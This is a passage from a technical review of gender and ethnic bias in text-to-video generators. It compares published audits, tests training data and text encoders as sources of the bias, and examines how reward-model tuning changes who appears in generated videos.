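VMDT and VBench++ are easier to reconcile, because opposite biases cancel out in VMDT's average but not in VBench++'s. If VideoCrafter2 showed only men for two thirds of the prompts and only women for the rest, its VMDT result would be about 67% men, but it would get the worst possible VBench++ score. The real pattern is probably milder, with VideoCrafter2 strongly favoring men for some prompts and women for others.

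The disagreement about ethnicity is harder to resolve. VideoBiasEval's labellers found no Indian people among VideoCrafter2's 420 person-only videos, but VMDT's scores imply that about 9% of the people in its activity videos were South Asian. VMDT has no category for Middle Eastern or Latino people, so its classifier may have put some of them in the South Asian group. But VideoBiasEval found only 21 people from those two groups, or 5% of the videos, which is too few to account for the full 9%. Running both labellers on both sets of videos would show how much of the difference comes from the labels.

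### Stereotyped jobs in Open-Sora and Sora

A model's overall share of men can hide strong stereotypes about particular jobs. When Zhong and colleagues tested Open-Sora before any correction, human annotators labeled every CEO as a man. The video fair ratios imply that about 96% of doctors were men (0.153) and about 99% of nurses were women (0.192). Teachers were close to balanced, at roughly 63% women (0.009).

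The average over the four jobs is about 59% men, which looks like a mild skew. VMDT's average for OpenSora 1.2 was 70% men over 62 occupations, and it may also combine similar extremes in individual occupations. The two results are compatible, although the audits may have used different versions of the model.

These stereotypes are more extreme than the real imbalance in the US workforce, where more than a third of doctors are women and about one in eight nurses is a man. In a separate test, Zhong and colleagues named the gender in the prompt, and the videos consistently followed it, even when it was the less common gender.

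OpenAI's Sora shows much the same pattern. In *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025) ran 12 short prompts ten times each. All the nurses and secretaries were women, while all the muscular people and nearly all the CEOs were men. Attractive, frail, shy and emotional people were mostly women, and confident and rational people were mostly men. Only the "ugly" and "doctor" prompts produced a fairly even mix of men and women. When they added "It could be male or female" to the CEO prompt, Sora still showed a man all ten times.

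The result for doctors conflicts with VEAT, in which human raters saw men in more than 27 of Sora's 30 videos. It also conflicts with Nadeem and colleagues' own discussion, which lists doctors among the mostly male jobs. If nine in ten of Sora's doctors were men, the chance of seeing six or fewer men in ten videos would be about 1%. The prompt, "A doctor working", should have raised the share of men, because Sun and colleagues found that "working" made Sora's videos more male. OpenAI may have changed Sora between the two audits.

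Sun and colleagues also compared Sora's associations with US employment. Across 17 occupations, the gender effect sizes correlated at 0.93 with the percentage of men in each job, and the race effect sizes correlated at 0.83 with the percentage of White workers. Even for five jobs chosen for their association with Black workers, such as bus driver and janitor, the videos were closer on average to the reference videos of European Americans. The effect size was 0.27, compared with 0.93 for five jobs associated with White workers. Some lean in that direction is expected, since 55% to 63% of US workers in the five jobs associated with Black workers are White.

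Across the seven awards, the correlation between the race effect sizes and the share of non-Black winners was 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one outlier can produce a very high correlation in such a small set. The Nobel Peace Prize is far from the rest, with 12 Black laureates out of 111, while no other award had more than four Black winners.

VEAT also tests whether a model associates a group with good or bad things. Sun and colleagues generated videos for pleasant words such as "peace" and unpleasant ones such as "murder", then compared them with videos of different groups. Videos of European Americans were closer to the pleasant videos than those of African Americans were, with an effect size of 1.13. Videos of women were closer than those of men, at 1.07. The gap between White and Black men was larger, at 1.41, but the difference between White and Black women was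 not significant.

These effects are large, but they may not come entirely from Sora, because CLIP could place pictures of Black men closer to unpleasant images regardless of the pictures' source. Repeating the test with real footage of comparable people would show how much CLIP contributes.

### Newer open models

CogVideoX-5B, OpenSora 1.2 and Vchitect-2.0 are the newest open models that any of these audits tested for both gender and race, and video generation has advanced a great deal since. *CultureScore* (Rani, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer open models Wan 2.2 and LTX-2, along with Google's Veo 3.1 Fast, but it didn't measure who appears by default. Its prompts describe scenes from ten countries, such as a Muslim Indian family eating a halal feast, and a vision-language model answers questions about whether the people, behavior and setting match the prompt.

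| Model | People | Behavior | Setting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 51.3% | about 50% | 69.3% | 56.8% |
| LTX-2 | 45.0% | 47.0% | 62.1% | 51.4% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 41.9% | 52.1% | 59.0% | 51.0% |

All three models did best on the setting. LTX-2's 45% score for people covers clothing and other details as well as ethnicity, so it doesn't mean that 55% of its videos showed the wrong ethnicity. It does suggest that even recent models don't reliably show people who match the culture named in the prompt. Rani and colleagues ran Veo on only a tenth of the prompts because of the cost, so its half-point overall difference from LTX-2 means little.

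Higher visual quality did not bring better representation. LTX-2 scored highest for visual quality, but annotators from the countries concerned ranked it last for cultural accuracy. Wan 2.2 scored lowest for visual quality and highest for cultural accuracy.

The results for individual countries also give little sign of a simple White default. Wan 2.2 scored 49.1% for Poland, well below its average, although such a default should make Polish people comparatively easy to show. The test is imperfect because the country scores cover gestures and settings as well as people. Prompts that name Poland also can't establish whom Wan 2.2 would show if no country were named. Finding that out would take a few hundred person-only videos from the model.

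## Testing training data and text encoders as sources of the bias

ModelScope and VideoCrafter2 may have learned from their training videos to show mostly men. The bias could also start in the text encoder, before the model generates any picture. Researchers have tested both explanations but have not established the source of the bias.

### The people in WebVid-10M

Cai and colleagues searched for their 42 verbs in WebVid-10M, a stock footage dataset used to train both models. They found 469,153 matching videos with a gender attribute and 67,081 with an ethnicity attribute.

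| | WebVid-10M | ModelScope | VideoCrafter2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender score (PBS_G) | −0.11 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Men | about 45% | 74% | 88% |
| White people | about 39% | 97% | 89% |
| Southeast Asian people | more than an equal share (14%) | none | none |

The WebVid-10M footage leans slightly toward women, while both models lean strongly toward men. Cai and colleagues conclude that the male default doesn't come from this footage and "likely originates" in Stable Diffusion, the underlying image model. They also write that the models reproduce and exaggerate the footage's ethnic skew. The figures for White people fit that claim, but Southeast Asian people were over-represented in the footage and never appeared in either model's person-only videos.

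A difference in averages doesn't rule out the footage as an influence. Stable Diffusion might supply a general lean toward men, while the footage determines which verbs lead the models to generate more women. Cai and colleagues could check this by correlating the gender scores they have for each verb in the footage and in the models.

### Captions that name no gender or ethnicity

There are a seventh as many ethnicity labels as gender labels, which suggests that the attributes came from captions. Stock captions often mention "a young woman" but less often give her ethnicity. VideoBiasEval's labellers always have to choose an ethnicity, so if they had labelled the footage, the two totals would be about equal.

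If so, the count leaves out videos with captions like "person cooking dinner", which most resemble the test prompts. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that leaving out such captions makes a large difference for Stable Diffusion. Women made up 25% of the engineers in its training images but only 10% of those it generated, so the model seemed to amplify the bias. However, women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions named a gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't, so the model's output matched the training images whose captions most resembled its prompts.

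Caption writers seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. The captions named a gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Across 62 occupations, the generated images were on average 12.6 percentage points further from an even split than the training images. When Seshadri and colleagues used only training images whose captions named no gender and closely resembled the prompts, the gap fell to 4.4 points.

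WebVid-10M may have the same problem. If men made up 74% of the people in videos whose captions don't state a gender, ModelScope could be reproducing those videos accurately, even though women are the majority where captions do state one. The comparison is also inexact because VideoBiasEval's gender prompts name an ethnicity, and similar captions, such as "Asian person cooking", are probably rare.

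The effect on ethnicity could be larger. At least 402,000 of the videos with a gender attribute have no ethnicity attribute. If 90% of those showed White people (an invented figure), the White share of the footage would be about 83% instead of 39%, and most of the apparent exaggeration would disappear. Captioning habits could also explain the missing Southeast Asian people. If captions nearly always name their ethnicity or country, a model may learn to show them only when the prompt does too. Running the labellers on a few thousand videos with no stated attributes would test both ideas.

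### The image model underneath

Cai and colleagues ruled out the footage and so attributed the male default to Stable Diffusion, without testing it. That conclusion follows only if there are no other possible sources, and there are several. Wang and colleagues trained ModelScope with batches of 1,400 captioned images alongside 3,200 video clips, so still images were a substantial part of its training. VideoCrafter2's last training images came from Midjourney. Both models also use a CLIP text encoder and classifier-free guidance, and guidance can exaggerate a small imbalance. Guidance is the easiest of these to check, because an auditor can lower the guidance scale and rerun the same prompts.

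Stable Diffusion can't be the whole explanation either, because both video models started from version 2.1 but differ widely in their share of men.

There is some direct evidence that version 2.1 defaults to men. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, generated 50 images of "a front-facing photo of a person" and used CLIP to compare them with images from more specific prompts. The average similarity was 0.64 for men and 0.59 for women, and 0.71 for people from Europe and 0.41 for people from Asia. These scores don't measure how many of the images show men, so the small gender gap could mean that many more of them do, or just that the people pictured have short hair and plain clothes. The portraits also don't show how verbs in a prompt affect the images.

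The missing test is to give Stable Diffusion 2.1 the same prompts as the video models and have the same labellers classify the images, which take much less compute to generate than videos. If about 74% of the people in the images were men, ModelScope probably inherited its default to men from Stable Diffusion. If the split were close to even, the default must have come from later training or from the way the video model generates its output.

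ModelScope's developers could test this more precisely. Wang and colleagues set the output of the new motion layers to zero at the start of training, so the model began by generating separate frames much as Stable Diffusion would. If they saved copies of the model at different points in training, they could run the prompts on each one and see when the share of men changed.

A match would not explain where Stable Diffusion got the bias. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled about 200 million people in a large web dataset similar to Stable Diffusion's training data, 42% as men and 35% as women, with the rest mixed or unclear. Men made up about 55% of the people with a clear gender, far below their share in either video model.

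Girrbach and colleagues also compared the dataset with images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, using words such as "sailor" and "homeowner". The share of women in training images captioned with a word explained about 64% of the variation in the share of women generated for that word. This helps explain why some words produce more women than others, but not a general male default, because the correlation would be just as strong if every word produced 20 percentage points more men. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared in captions of images showing non-White people.

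### Measuring gender in the text encoder

Zhong and colleagues looked for the bias in CLIP, one of Open-Sora's two text encoders. They calculated a "gender-leaning score" for 16 occupations in four steps:

1. They wrote neutral, male and female versions of the same prompts, such as "A CEO is writing a report", "A male CEO is writing a report" and "A female CEO is writing a report". CLIP turned the three sets into vectors $n$, $m$ and $f$.
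2. They calculated $b = n \cdot m - n \cdot f$, which is positive if the neutral vector is closer to the male one.
3. They took the direction from $f$ to $m$ for each occupation and reversed it if $b$ was negative. They then combined the 16 directions into one gender axis $g$, giving more weight to occupations with a larger $b$ in either direction.
4. They projected the neutral vector onto this axis. The score is $s = n \cdot g$, and its sign shows which gender the occupation leans toward.

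The reversal in the third step is odd. If CEO's direction points toward men and nurse's toward women, the two partly cancel, so the axis depends on which occupations are in the list. A score of zero isn't necessarily neutral either, because $n$ also represents the job itself. The midpoint between $m$ and $f$ would be a more meaningful zero.

To check the scores against real output, Zhong and colleagues generated 100 videos from neutral prompts for each of four occupations. The videos mostly showed men as CEOs and doctors, whose scores leaned male, and women as nurses and teachers, whose scores leaned female. The researchers concluded that the text encoder is the primary source of the bias.

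Four matches are weak support for this, because US employment figures would have predicted the same four directions even though they don't control the model. The encoder and the denoising network probably learned from similar web images, so they could agree even if neither influenced the other. Girrbach and colleagues found that their dataset explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender associations, about as much as it explained in Stable Diffusion's images.

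Suppose the text encoder simply replaced "CEO" with the number 4,127, which contains no information about gender. If most of the CEOs in the training pictures were men, the denoising network would still learn to generate men for 4,127.

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, measured how close neutral prompts were to masculine and feminine versions at different stages of image generation. Their results include a natural comparison between two versions of the model:

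| Similarity to the neutral prompt | Masculine | Feminine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4, text vectors | 0.931 | 0.909 | 0.022 |
| Version 2.1, text vectors | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.002 |
| Version 1.4, after denoising | 0.798 | 0.770 | 0.028 |
| Version 2.1, after denoising | 0.782 | 0.755 | 0.027 |

The gap in the text vectors was about a tenth as large in version 2.1, but the gap after denoising hardly changed. If the text encoder were the main source, both gaps would probably have shrunk. This is only weak evidence against the text encoder as the main source, because similarities from different encoders aren't on the same scale and other parts of the model changed too.

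The text encoder does seem to contribute to the bias. *LightFair* (2025) reports that debiasing Stable Diffusion's text encoder made its images less biased, but that the denoising network amplified whatever bias it received. A reasonable guess is that both parts matter, but nobody has measured their relative contributions well for video.

### Correcting the text embedding

Zhong and colleagues designed FairT2V to reduce bias without retraining the model. It replaces the prompt's CLIP vector with one on the arc between two anchors, such as the vectors for "a male CEO" and "a female CEO":

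$$v_{fair} = \frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,v_{maj} + \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,v_{min}$$

Here $v_{maj}$ is the anchor for the more common gender in the occupation, $v_{min}$ is the other anchor, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the new vector is halfway between the two. If the original prompt is 10 degrees from the male anchor and 20 degrees from the female one, FairT2V sets $\lambda$ to 10/30, which moves the new vector past the midpoint, closer to the female anchor, to counter the prompt's original lean toward the male one.

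When the prompt is already closer to the minority anchor, the printed formula wrongly makes $\lambda$ negative and places the new vector beyond that anchor. For a nearly balanced prompt, a tiny difference could change $\lambda$ from 0.5 to −0.5. This may be a misprint, but if the software uses the same rule, it could overcorrect for occupations such as teacher.

FairT2V uses the new vector only in the early denoising steps, when the figure's identity is forming, and then switches back to the original. A formula sets the switch at or after the halfway point, and only just after it when the two vectors are similar. With a cosine similarity of 0.9, the switch comes after 26 of 50 steps.

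Zhong and colleagues compared FairT2V with two methods from image generation. FairDiff adds "female person" or "male person" to the prompt at random. FairImagen tries to remove gender information from the text vector. The table converts the video fair ratios from human labels into the approximate share of whichever gender was more common:

| Occupation | Uncorrected | FairImagen | FairT2V | FairDiff |
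|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 100% | 100% | 78% | 58% |
| Doctor | 96% | 91% | 68% | 50% |
| Nurse | 99% | 97% | 71% | 61% |
| Teacher | 63% | 62% | 62% | 56% |

FairDiff did best. It in effect picks male or female with equal probability for each video, and Open-Sora reliably follows a stated gender, so the result is unsurprising. FairImagen had little effect, either because it left too much gender information in the vector or because the denoising network adds gender itself.

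With Gemini's labels, FairT2V lowered the ratio for CEOs from 0.135 to 0.028. It raised the ratio for teachers from 0.007 to 0.021, which means the share of one gender rose from about 62% to 70%. Zhong and colleagues still write that FairT2V avoids amplifying bias in balanced cases. The human labels support this claim, so Gemini may have mislabelled some of the teachers.

FairT2V's success shows that changing the text vector can change who appears, but it doesn't show that the vector caused the original bias. The direction of the remaining skew would be more informative, but the fair ratio is the same whether 78% of the corrected CEOs were men or women. If 78% were men, even though the new vector was closer to "a female CEO", the denoising network must have a strong male bias of its own, whereas if 78% were women, FairT2V overcorrected.

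FairT2V appears to reduce video quality only slightly. One automatic measure of picture quality improved for all four occupations, while fit to the prompt fell slightly for three. FairDiff's videos scored worse than FairT2V's on Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how far a set of videos is from a reference set. The uncorrected videos have no score on this measure, so they may have been the reference. If so, the measure partly penalises a method for changing the people in the videos, which is the method's purpose.

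Correcting only T5, Open-Sora's other text encoder, produced an average ratio of 0.122 for CEOs and doctors, compared with 0.025 for correcting only CLIP. Zhong and colleagues call the T5 result severe overcorrection. But the uncorrected average for these occupations was 0.121, so the T5 correction might seem to have had no effect.

The T5 correction must have pushed the mix strongly toward one gender, because correcting both encoders also gave 0.122. If the T5 correction had no effect, that result should have been close to the 0.025 from correcting CLIP alone. For nurses and teachers, the T5 correction gave 0.147, well above the uncorrected average of about 0.09. Counts of men and women would show whether the researchers are right about overcorrection.

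These results also make it uncertain whether FairT2V would work on ModelScope. Zhong and colleagues attribute the trouble with T5 to its use of a separate vector for each word or word fragment, whereas FairT2V changes a single CLIP vector for the whole prompt. ModelScope uses CLIP, but its denoising network also receives a separate vector for each word or word fragment.

### Asking Sora to avoid stereotypes

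Users of a closed model can change the prompt but can't edit the model's text vectors. Sun and colleagues added "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" to their Sora prompts for occupations and awards, and also tried the sentence with "response" instead of "output".

The added sentences moved the videos toward women and Black people, whatever the starting point. This reduced the bias for jobs associated with men or White people, but videos of nurses and elementary school teachers, which already leaned female, moved further in that direction. So did videos of Nobel Peace Prize winners, whose gender effect size went from −0.10 to −0.23 with one sentence and −0.26 with the other. With only 30 videos per set, that change could easily be due to chance.

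Sun and colleagues also count janitors and postal workers as cases where the sentences made bias worse, because Black workers are over-represented in these jobs in the US. However, Sora's videos of the five jobs associated with Black workers originally leaned White on average. The sentences reversed that lean, so "overshot" may describe the result better than "made worse".

A video model may respond to what the added sentence's words are associated with in its training data, rather than follow the sentence as an instruction. Words such as "unbiased" and "stereotypes" probably appear in captions of pictures about discrimination, which may often show women and Black people. That would explain why the videos moved in the same direction regardless of where they started. Alternatively, a language model inside Sora may have rewritten the prompts to ask for more women and Black people. Adding the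 same sentence to ModelScope's prompts, without a rewriter, would help separate these explanations.

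## Testing the effect of reward tuning

Reward tuning is the only suspected cause of bias that researchers have tested by retraining a video model. Cai and colleagues looked for gender and ethnicity preferences in the choices people make between images, then in the reward models trained on those choices, and finally in the videos VCM-VC2 generated after tuning with each reward model. Their results show that the choice of reward model can greatly change the share of men in the videos, but are less convincing about how a preference passes from people's choices to the videos.

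### What people chose

HPSv2.0 was trained on the public dataset HPDv2, and PickScore, another reward model, was trained on the public dataset Pick-a-Pic. Each entry contains a caption, two images and a person's choice between them. Cai and colleagues kept the entries involving one of their 42 verbs, which left 28,783 from HPDv2 (about 7% of its pairs) and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic.

The measure of gender preference used only pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. In HPDv2, people preferred the man for 18 of the 26 verbs with usable pairs. In Pick-a-Pic, they preferred the woman for 11 of 18. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. The HPDv2 result is therefore suggestive, while the Pick-a-Pic result is close to what chance would produce. Counting verbs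 also ignores the size of each preference, since a verb for which people chose the man 51% of the time counts as much as one for which they chose him 90% of the time.

The paper also reports a strong preference for White people, with figures of 43% in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. The table's caption calls these figures a distribution, so they probably show how often each group appears. They can't be win rates, because White people would then have lost more comparisons than they won, and Southeast Asian people, at 0.2% in Pick-a-Pic, would have lost almost every time. To show a preference, the paper would need to report how often people choose images of White people over images of someone else, which it doesn't.

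The frequencies still matter because Southeast Asian people appear in so few Pick-a-Pic entries that PickScore had little data from which to learn what people like or dislike in pictures of them.

### What the reward models prefer

Cai and colleagues next used the image generator FLUX to make 100 images for each prompt, with every prompt naming both a gender and an ethnicity. Each reward model then scored the images against a prompt that left out the gender. For example, it scored a picture of an East Asian woman baking against "an East Asian person" baking. A reward model with no gender preference should give men and women the same average score.

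HPSv2.0 scored images of men 0.60 standard deviations higher than images of women. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about one for each gender, it would score the man higher in roughly two out of three random pairs. HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored women slightly higher, by 0.10 and 0.12, so they would favor the woman in only slightly more than half of such pairs. All three reward models started from CLIP, which scored women higher by 0.07, and neither HPSv2.1 (p = 0.62) nor PickScore (p = 0.41) differed significantly from it. Cai and colleagues nevertheless describe both as preferring women and use this to explain the video results.

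FLUX may also draw one gender better than the other for some actions, so a reward model's scores could reflect image quality rather than gender. But all the reward models scored the same images, so this can't easily explain why HPSv2.0 differs so much from the rest.

### Retraining the same video model

For the main experiment, Cai and colleagues tuned copies of VCM-VC2 for 200 steps, each with a different image reward model. They also tuned two copies with reward models they built, one to prefer men and the other to prefer women.

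| Reward model | Preference for men in images | Gender score of the videos | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (VCM-VC2) | – | 0.80 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 0.91 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% |
| built to prefer men | +1.53 | 0.96 | 98% |
| built to prefer women | −0.74 | 0.31 | 65% |

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of released models, because the copies shared a starting point and a training recipe. The gap between 96% and 61% is far too large to come from the random noise used to generate the videos. However, the paper describes only one training run per reward model, so how much the result would vary between runs is unknown. It also lacks a 200-step run with the reward switched off, which would show the effect of the extra training alone.

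Each change was in the direction the image scores suggested, but a stronger preference didn't always produce a larger change. HPSv2.1 had almost no gender preference, yet it lowered the videos' gender score by 0.58. The reward model built to prefer women had a preference seven times as strong and lowered the score by only 0.50. HPSv2.0 could raise the score by at most 0.20, because it was already 0.80 and can't exceed 1.

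The results for individual ethnic groups are even harder to explain as bias inherited from the reward model. PickScore scored Indian men above Indian women (+0.15), yet tuning with it reduced the share of men among Indian figures from 93% to 63%, the largest drop for any group. Its strongest preference for women was among Latino people (−0.35), where the share of men fell least, from 93% to 86%. Across all seven groups, the correlation between PickScore's preference for men and the change in the share of men is about −0.7, whereas inherited bias would make it positive. Seven groups are too few to establish a reversed relationship, but these results do not support the claim that the videos largely inherit the reward model's "bias profile".

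Part of the mismatch may arise because Cai and colleagues standardized the image scores. Tuning uses the raw scores, and standardizing removes differences in scale between reward models. Two reward models with the same standardized preference could therefore shift a video model by very different amounts.

### Attractiveness as a possible explanation

A reward model could also change the gender mix indirectly, by favoring something that usually accompanies one gender. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) found evidence that attractiveness plays this role.

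The researchers first asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank faces higher when they found them more attractive. They did this even when the instructions asked about image quality, although the effect was stronger when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference. The participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

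The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, producing 16,000 images, and compared the strength of each edit with the reward scores. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with both HPSv2.1 (0.68) and PickScore (0.64). For PickScore, youth (0.56) and lipstick (0.51) were also among the top five. The researchers acknowledge that the editing tool may have changed several of these attributes together.

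One experiment used HPSv2.1 to improve 300 generated faces by adjusting the starting noise. According to an automatic classifier, 61 faces changed from male to female and only three changed the other way. Almost every face whose apparent age changed became younger. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning an image model with PickScore also made faces younger and more feminine.

If HPSv2.1 and PickScore mainly reward attractive young faces, that could explain why they changed VCM-VC2 so much. The FLUX test compares finished images of men and women, and the two sets may be about equally attractive. Tuning can make the people in the videos younger and prettier, and those features may appear more often on women in the pictures these models learned from. Labelling the apparent age of the people in the tuned videos would be a simple check.

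A larger share of women wouldn't necessarily mean that women were portrayed better, either. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted the starting noise of three image generators to raise scores from several reward models. Their prompts described ordinary situations such as holding a book or eating a banana. With PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Nobody has reported whether videos from models tuned with PickScore changed in the same way, and VideoBiasEval has no score that would detect such a change.

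An average close to balance can also hide stereotypes about particular actions. The published effect size for HPSv2.1 implies that the change in gender score had a standard deviation of about 0.34 across the 42 verbs, more than twice what chance would produce with 70 videos per verb. The videos for some verbs therefore probably switched to showing mostly women, while those for others still showed mostly men.

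### Rewards built to prefer one gender

To build their own reward models, Cai and colleagues paired FLUX images of men and women of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. They used 100 images of each gender for every combination of 42 verbs and seven ethnicities, which gave 42 × 7 × 100 × 100 = 2.94 million pairs. In one dataset they always labelled the image of the man as better, and in the other the image of the woman. They added about 538,000 pairs of images without faces from HPDv2, then trained a copy of CLIP on each dataset.

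Tuning with the reward model built to prefer men raised the share of men from 90% to 98%. Tuning with the one built to prefer women lowered the share from 90% to 65%, still a majority, even though that model was trained to choose the woman every time. More tuning steps or a heavier weight on the reward might have changed the share further.

This tuning affected some actions far more than others. The woman-preferring model increased the share of women particularly for baking, sleeping and sweeping, while the man-preferring one increased the share of men for exercising, rowing and cooking. A developer who used the woman-preferring model to correct an overall male skew could therefore end up with videos in which women sweep and men row.

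Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model. They argue that because VCM-VC2 already favors men, a neutral reward would "merely reinforce existing imbalances" and a bias in the opposite direction is needed to correct them. A neutral reward might leave the imbalance in place, but it's less clear why it would strengthen it. HPSv2.1 was close to neutral in their own test and had the largest effect. A neutral reward would also have been a useful control, because any change it caused in the gender mix couldn't come from a direct preference for men or women.

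They suggest that developers could instead mix pairs that favor men with pairs that favor women until the videos are balanced. This seems workable for balancing the average, but the right mixture would probably differ across verbs and video models.

The same method can make a model more biased, and Cai and colleagues warn that people could use it to exclude particular groups or produce propaganda. In their own experiment, women fell from about one in ten figures to one in fifty after only 200 steps of tuning.

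### Effects on ethnicity

The published ethnicity scores for these models contain the baseline error described earlier. After correction, the 420 person-only videos from each model divide as follows:

| Label | VCM-VC2 | HPSv2.0 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 374 (89%) | 364 (87%) | 390 (93%) | 371 (88%) |
| Middle Eastern | 34 | 56 | 30 | 36 |
| East Asian | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
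| Black | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Latino | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Indian or Southeast Asian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Published White score | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Tuning with HPSv2.1 raised the White share from 89% to 93%, but the published White score fell from 0.64 to 0.43. The score is the share minus a baseline, which rose from one quarter to one half because only two groups remained in the videos. Cai and colleagues interpreted the lower score as improved balance for White and Black people, although Black people no longer appeared in the videos.

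They also write that HPSv2.1 sharply reduced Latino representation, citing a score of −0.4352. That number is the change in the gender score for Latino people, which appears next to the ethnicity column in their table. VCM-VC2 generated at most two Latino figures, so tuning could not have removed more than that.

The paper's significance tests have the same baseline problem. The highly significant reductions in the White share that it reports for HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 come from the moving baseline. After correction, the White share rose by about 4 percentage points with HPSv2.1 (p ≈ 0.12), fell by about 2 with HPSv2.0 (p ≈ 0.5) and changed by less than one with PickScore, so the tests don't establish that any of the three reward models changed it.

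Experiments with still images have found much larger effects. Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for starting noise that made a generator show, for example, a Black female doctor when the prompt asked only for a doctor. They then adjusted the noise to raise a reward score and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed. With HPS, 89% of the non-White figures became White, compared with 76% with ImageReward, another reward model trained on human rankings, and 36% with CLIP.

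When the researchers adjusted the noise to lower the reward instead of raising it, non-White figures mostly stayed non-White. If any adjustment simply moved images back toward the White people the generators usually show, this shift should have happened in both directions. However, the researchers used CLIP to classify race, and HPS is itself a tuned version of CLIP, so the adjustments might sometimes fool the classifier without making much difference to a human viewer.

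Abdel Magid and colleagues also compared scores for matched pictures of different people. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". But HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest average score of the seven groups in the FLUX test by Cai and colleagues. The two tests used different pictures and prompts, and "HPS" could mean version 2.0 or 2.1, which may explain the conflict. The conflict is still a reason to distrust any single test of a reward model's racial preferences.

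The still-image results don't necessarily contradict the small changes in the videos. VCM-VC2 already showed White people in 89% of its person-only videos, so even tuning that strongly favored White people could raise that share by only 11 percentage points. Tuning a video model whose output starts with a varied mix of people would be a much better test.

### Does tuning make bias more persistent?

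Cai and colleagues argue that reward tuning both changes the amount of bias and makes it persist throughout a video. Their evidence is temporal attribute stability, which the table reports as the share of videos in which every frame had the same label.

| Model | Same gender in every frame | Same ethnicity in every frame |
|---|---|---|
| VCM-VC2 | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 98.3% | 70.5% |
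| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 94.1% | 75.6% |

Stability rose with all three reward models, including the two that greatly reduced the male skew. More stable labels therefore don't mean more bias.

Most of the increase may come from clearer pictures. On VBench, Li and colleagues found that image quality fell from 67.2 to 52.7 after distillation, then rose to 72.9 when they added HPSv2.1 to the training. Consistency of the main subject across frames fell from 96.9 to 94.0, then rose to 96.5. On this evidence, tuning reversed most or all of the damage from distillation but didn't make the subject more consistent than in VideoCrafter2. The paper doesn't include stability scores for VideoCrafter2 itself, which would show whether the same is true of the gender and ethnicity labels.

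Cai and colleagues also suggest that viewers are less likely to notice a stereotype in a polished video than in one full of glitches. That's plausible, but they didn't test it on viewers. The clips are also only 16 frames long, which is one second at the frame rate Li and colleagues used to train T2V-Turbo (16 frames per second).

### Why did T2V-Turbo stay mostly male?

The most serious conflict in the evidence on reward tuning involves the reward model HPSv2.1. When Cai and colleagues tuned VCM-VC2 with it, 61% of the figures were men. The released T2V-Turbo also learned from HPSv2.1, but 92% of its figures were men.

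Some of T2V-Turbo's male skew comes from distillation. The average gender score rose from 0.758 in VideoCrafter2 to 0.803 in VCM-VC2, which was distilled without a reward, and to 0.831 in T2V-Turbo. Distillation accounts for 0.045 of the 0.073 rise. The remaining 0.027 is small enough to be due to the random noise used to generate the videos.

Distillation also accounts for most of the changes that stood out when comparing the released models:

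| Figures in 420 videos | VideoCrafter2 | VCM-VC2 | T2V-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women (prompt names a Black person) | 80 | 47 | 40 |
| White women (prompt names a White person) | 53 | 44 | 27 |
| East Asian people (person-only prompts) | 21 | 7 | 3 |
| Middle Eastern people (person-only prompts) | 19 | 34 | 43 |

The fall in depictions of White women was the only change that happened mostly after the rewards were added. Most of each other change was already present in a model that had never been trained on human preferences, so it would be a mistake to attribute those changes to such preferences.

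That still leaves the question of why HPSv2.1 had so little effect on gender in T2V-Turbo. The two training procedures differ in several ways:

| | T2V-Turbo | VCM-VC2 tuned with HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | VideoCrafter2 | VCM-VC2, already distilled |
| Weight on HPSv2.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Video reward | InternVideo2, weight 2 | none |
| Training steps | 10,000 | 200 |
| Men in the videos | 92% | 61% |

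The video reward, InternVideo2, may favor men strongly enough to cancel the effect of HPSv2.1, though nobody has tested its gender preferences. The number of tuning steps could also matter, but it isn't obvious how. If a model generates many more women after 200 steps with HPSv2.1, it would normally generate at least as many after 10,000, unless an early shift later reverses. Starting from a distilled model might also make the gender mix easier to change.

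The experiment by Mannering and colleagues suggests that the conflict is less likely to be an artifact of one training run. They used different generators and a different way of raising the reward, and optimizing for HPSv2.1 still changed many more men into women than women into men, though T2V-Turbo seems to be the exception.

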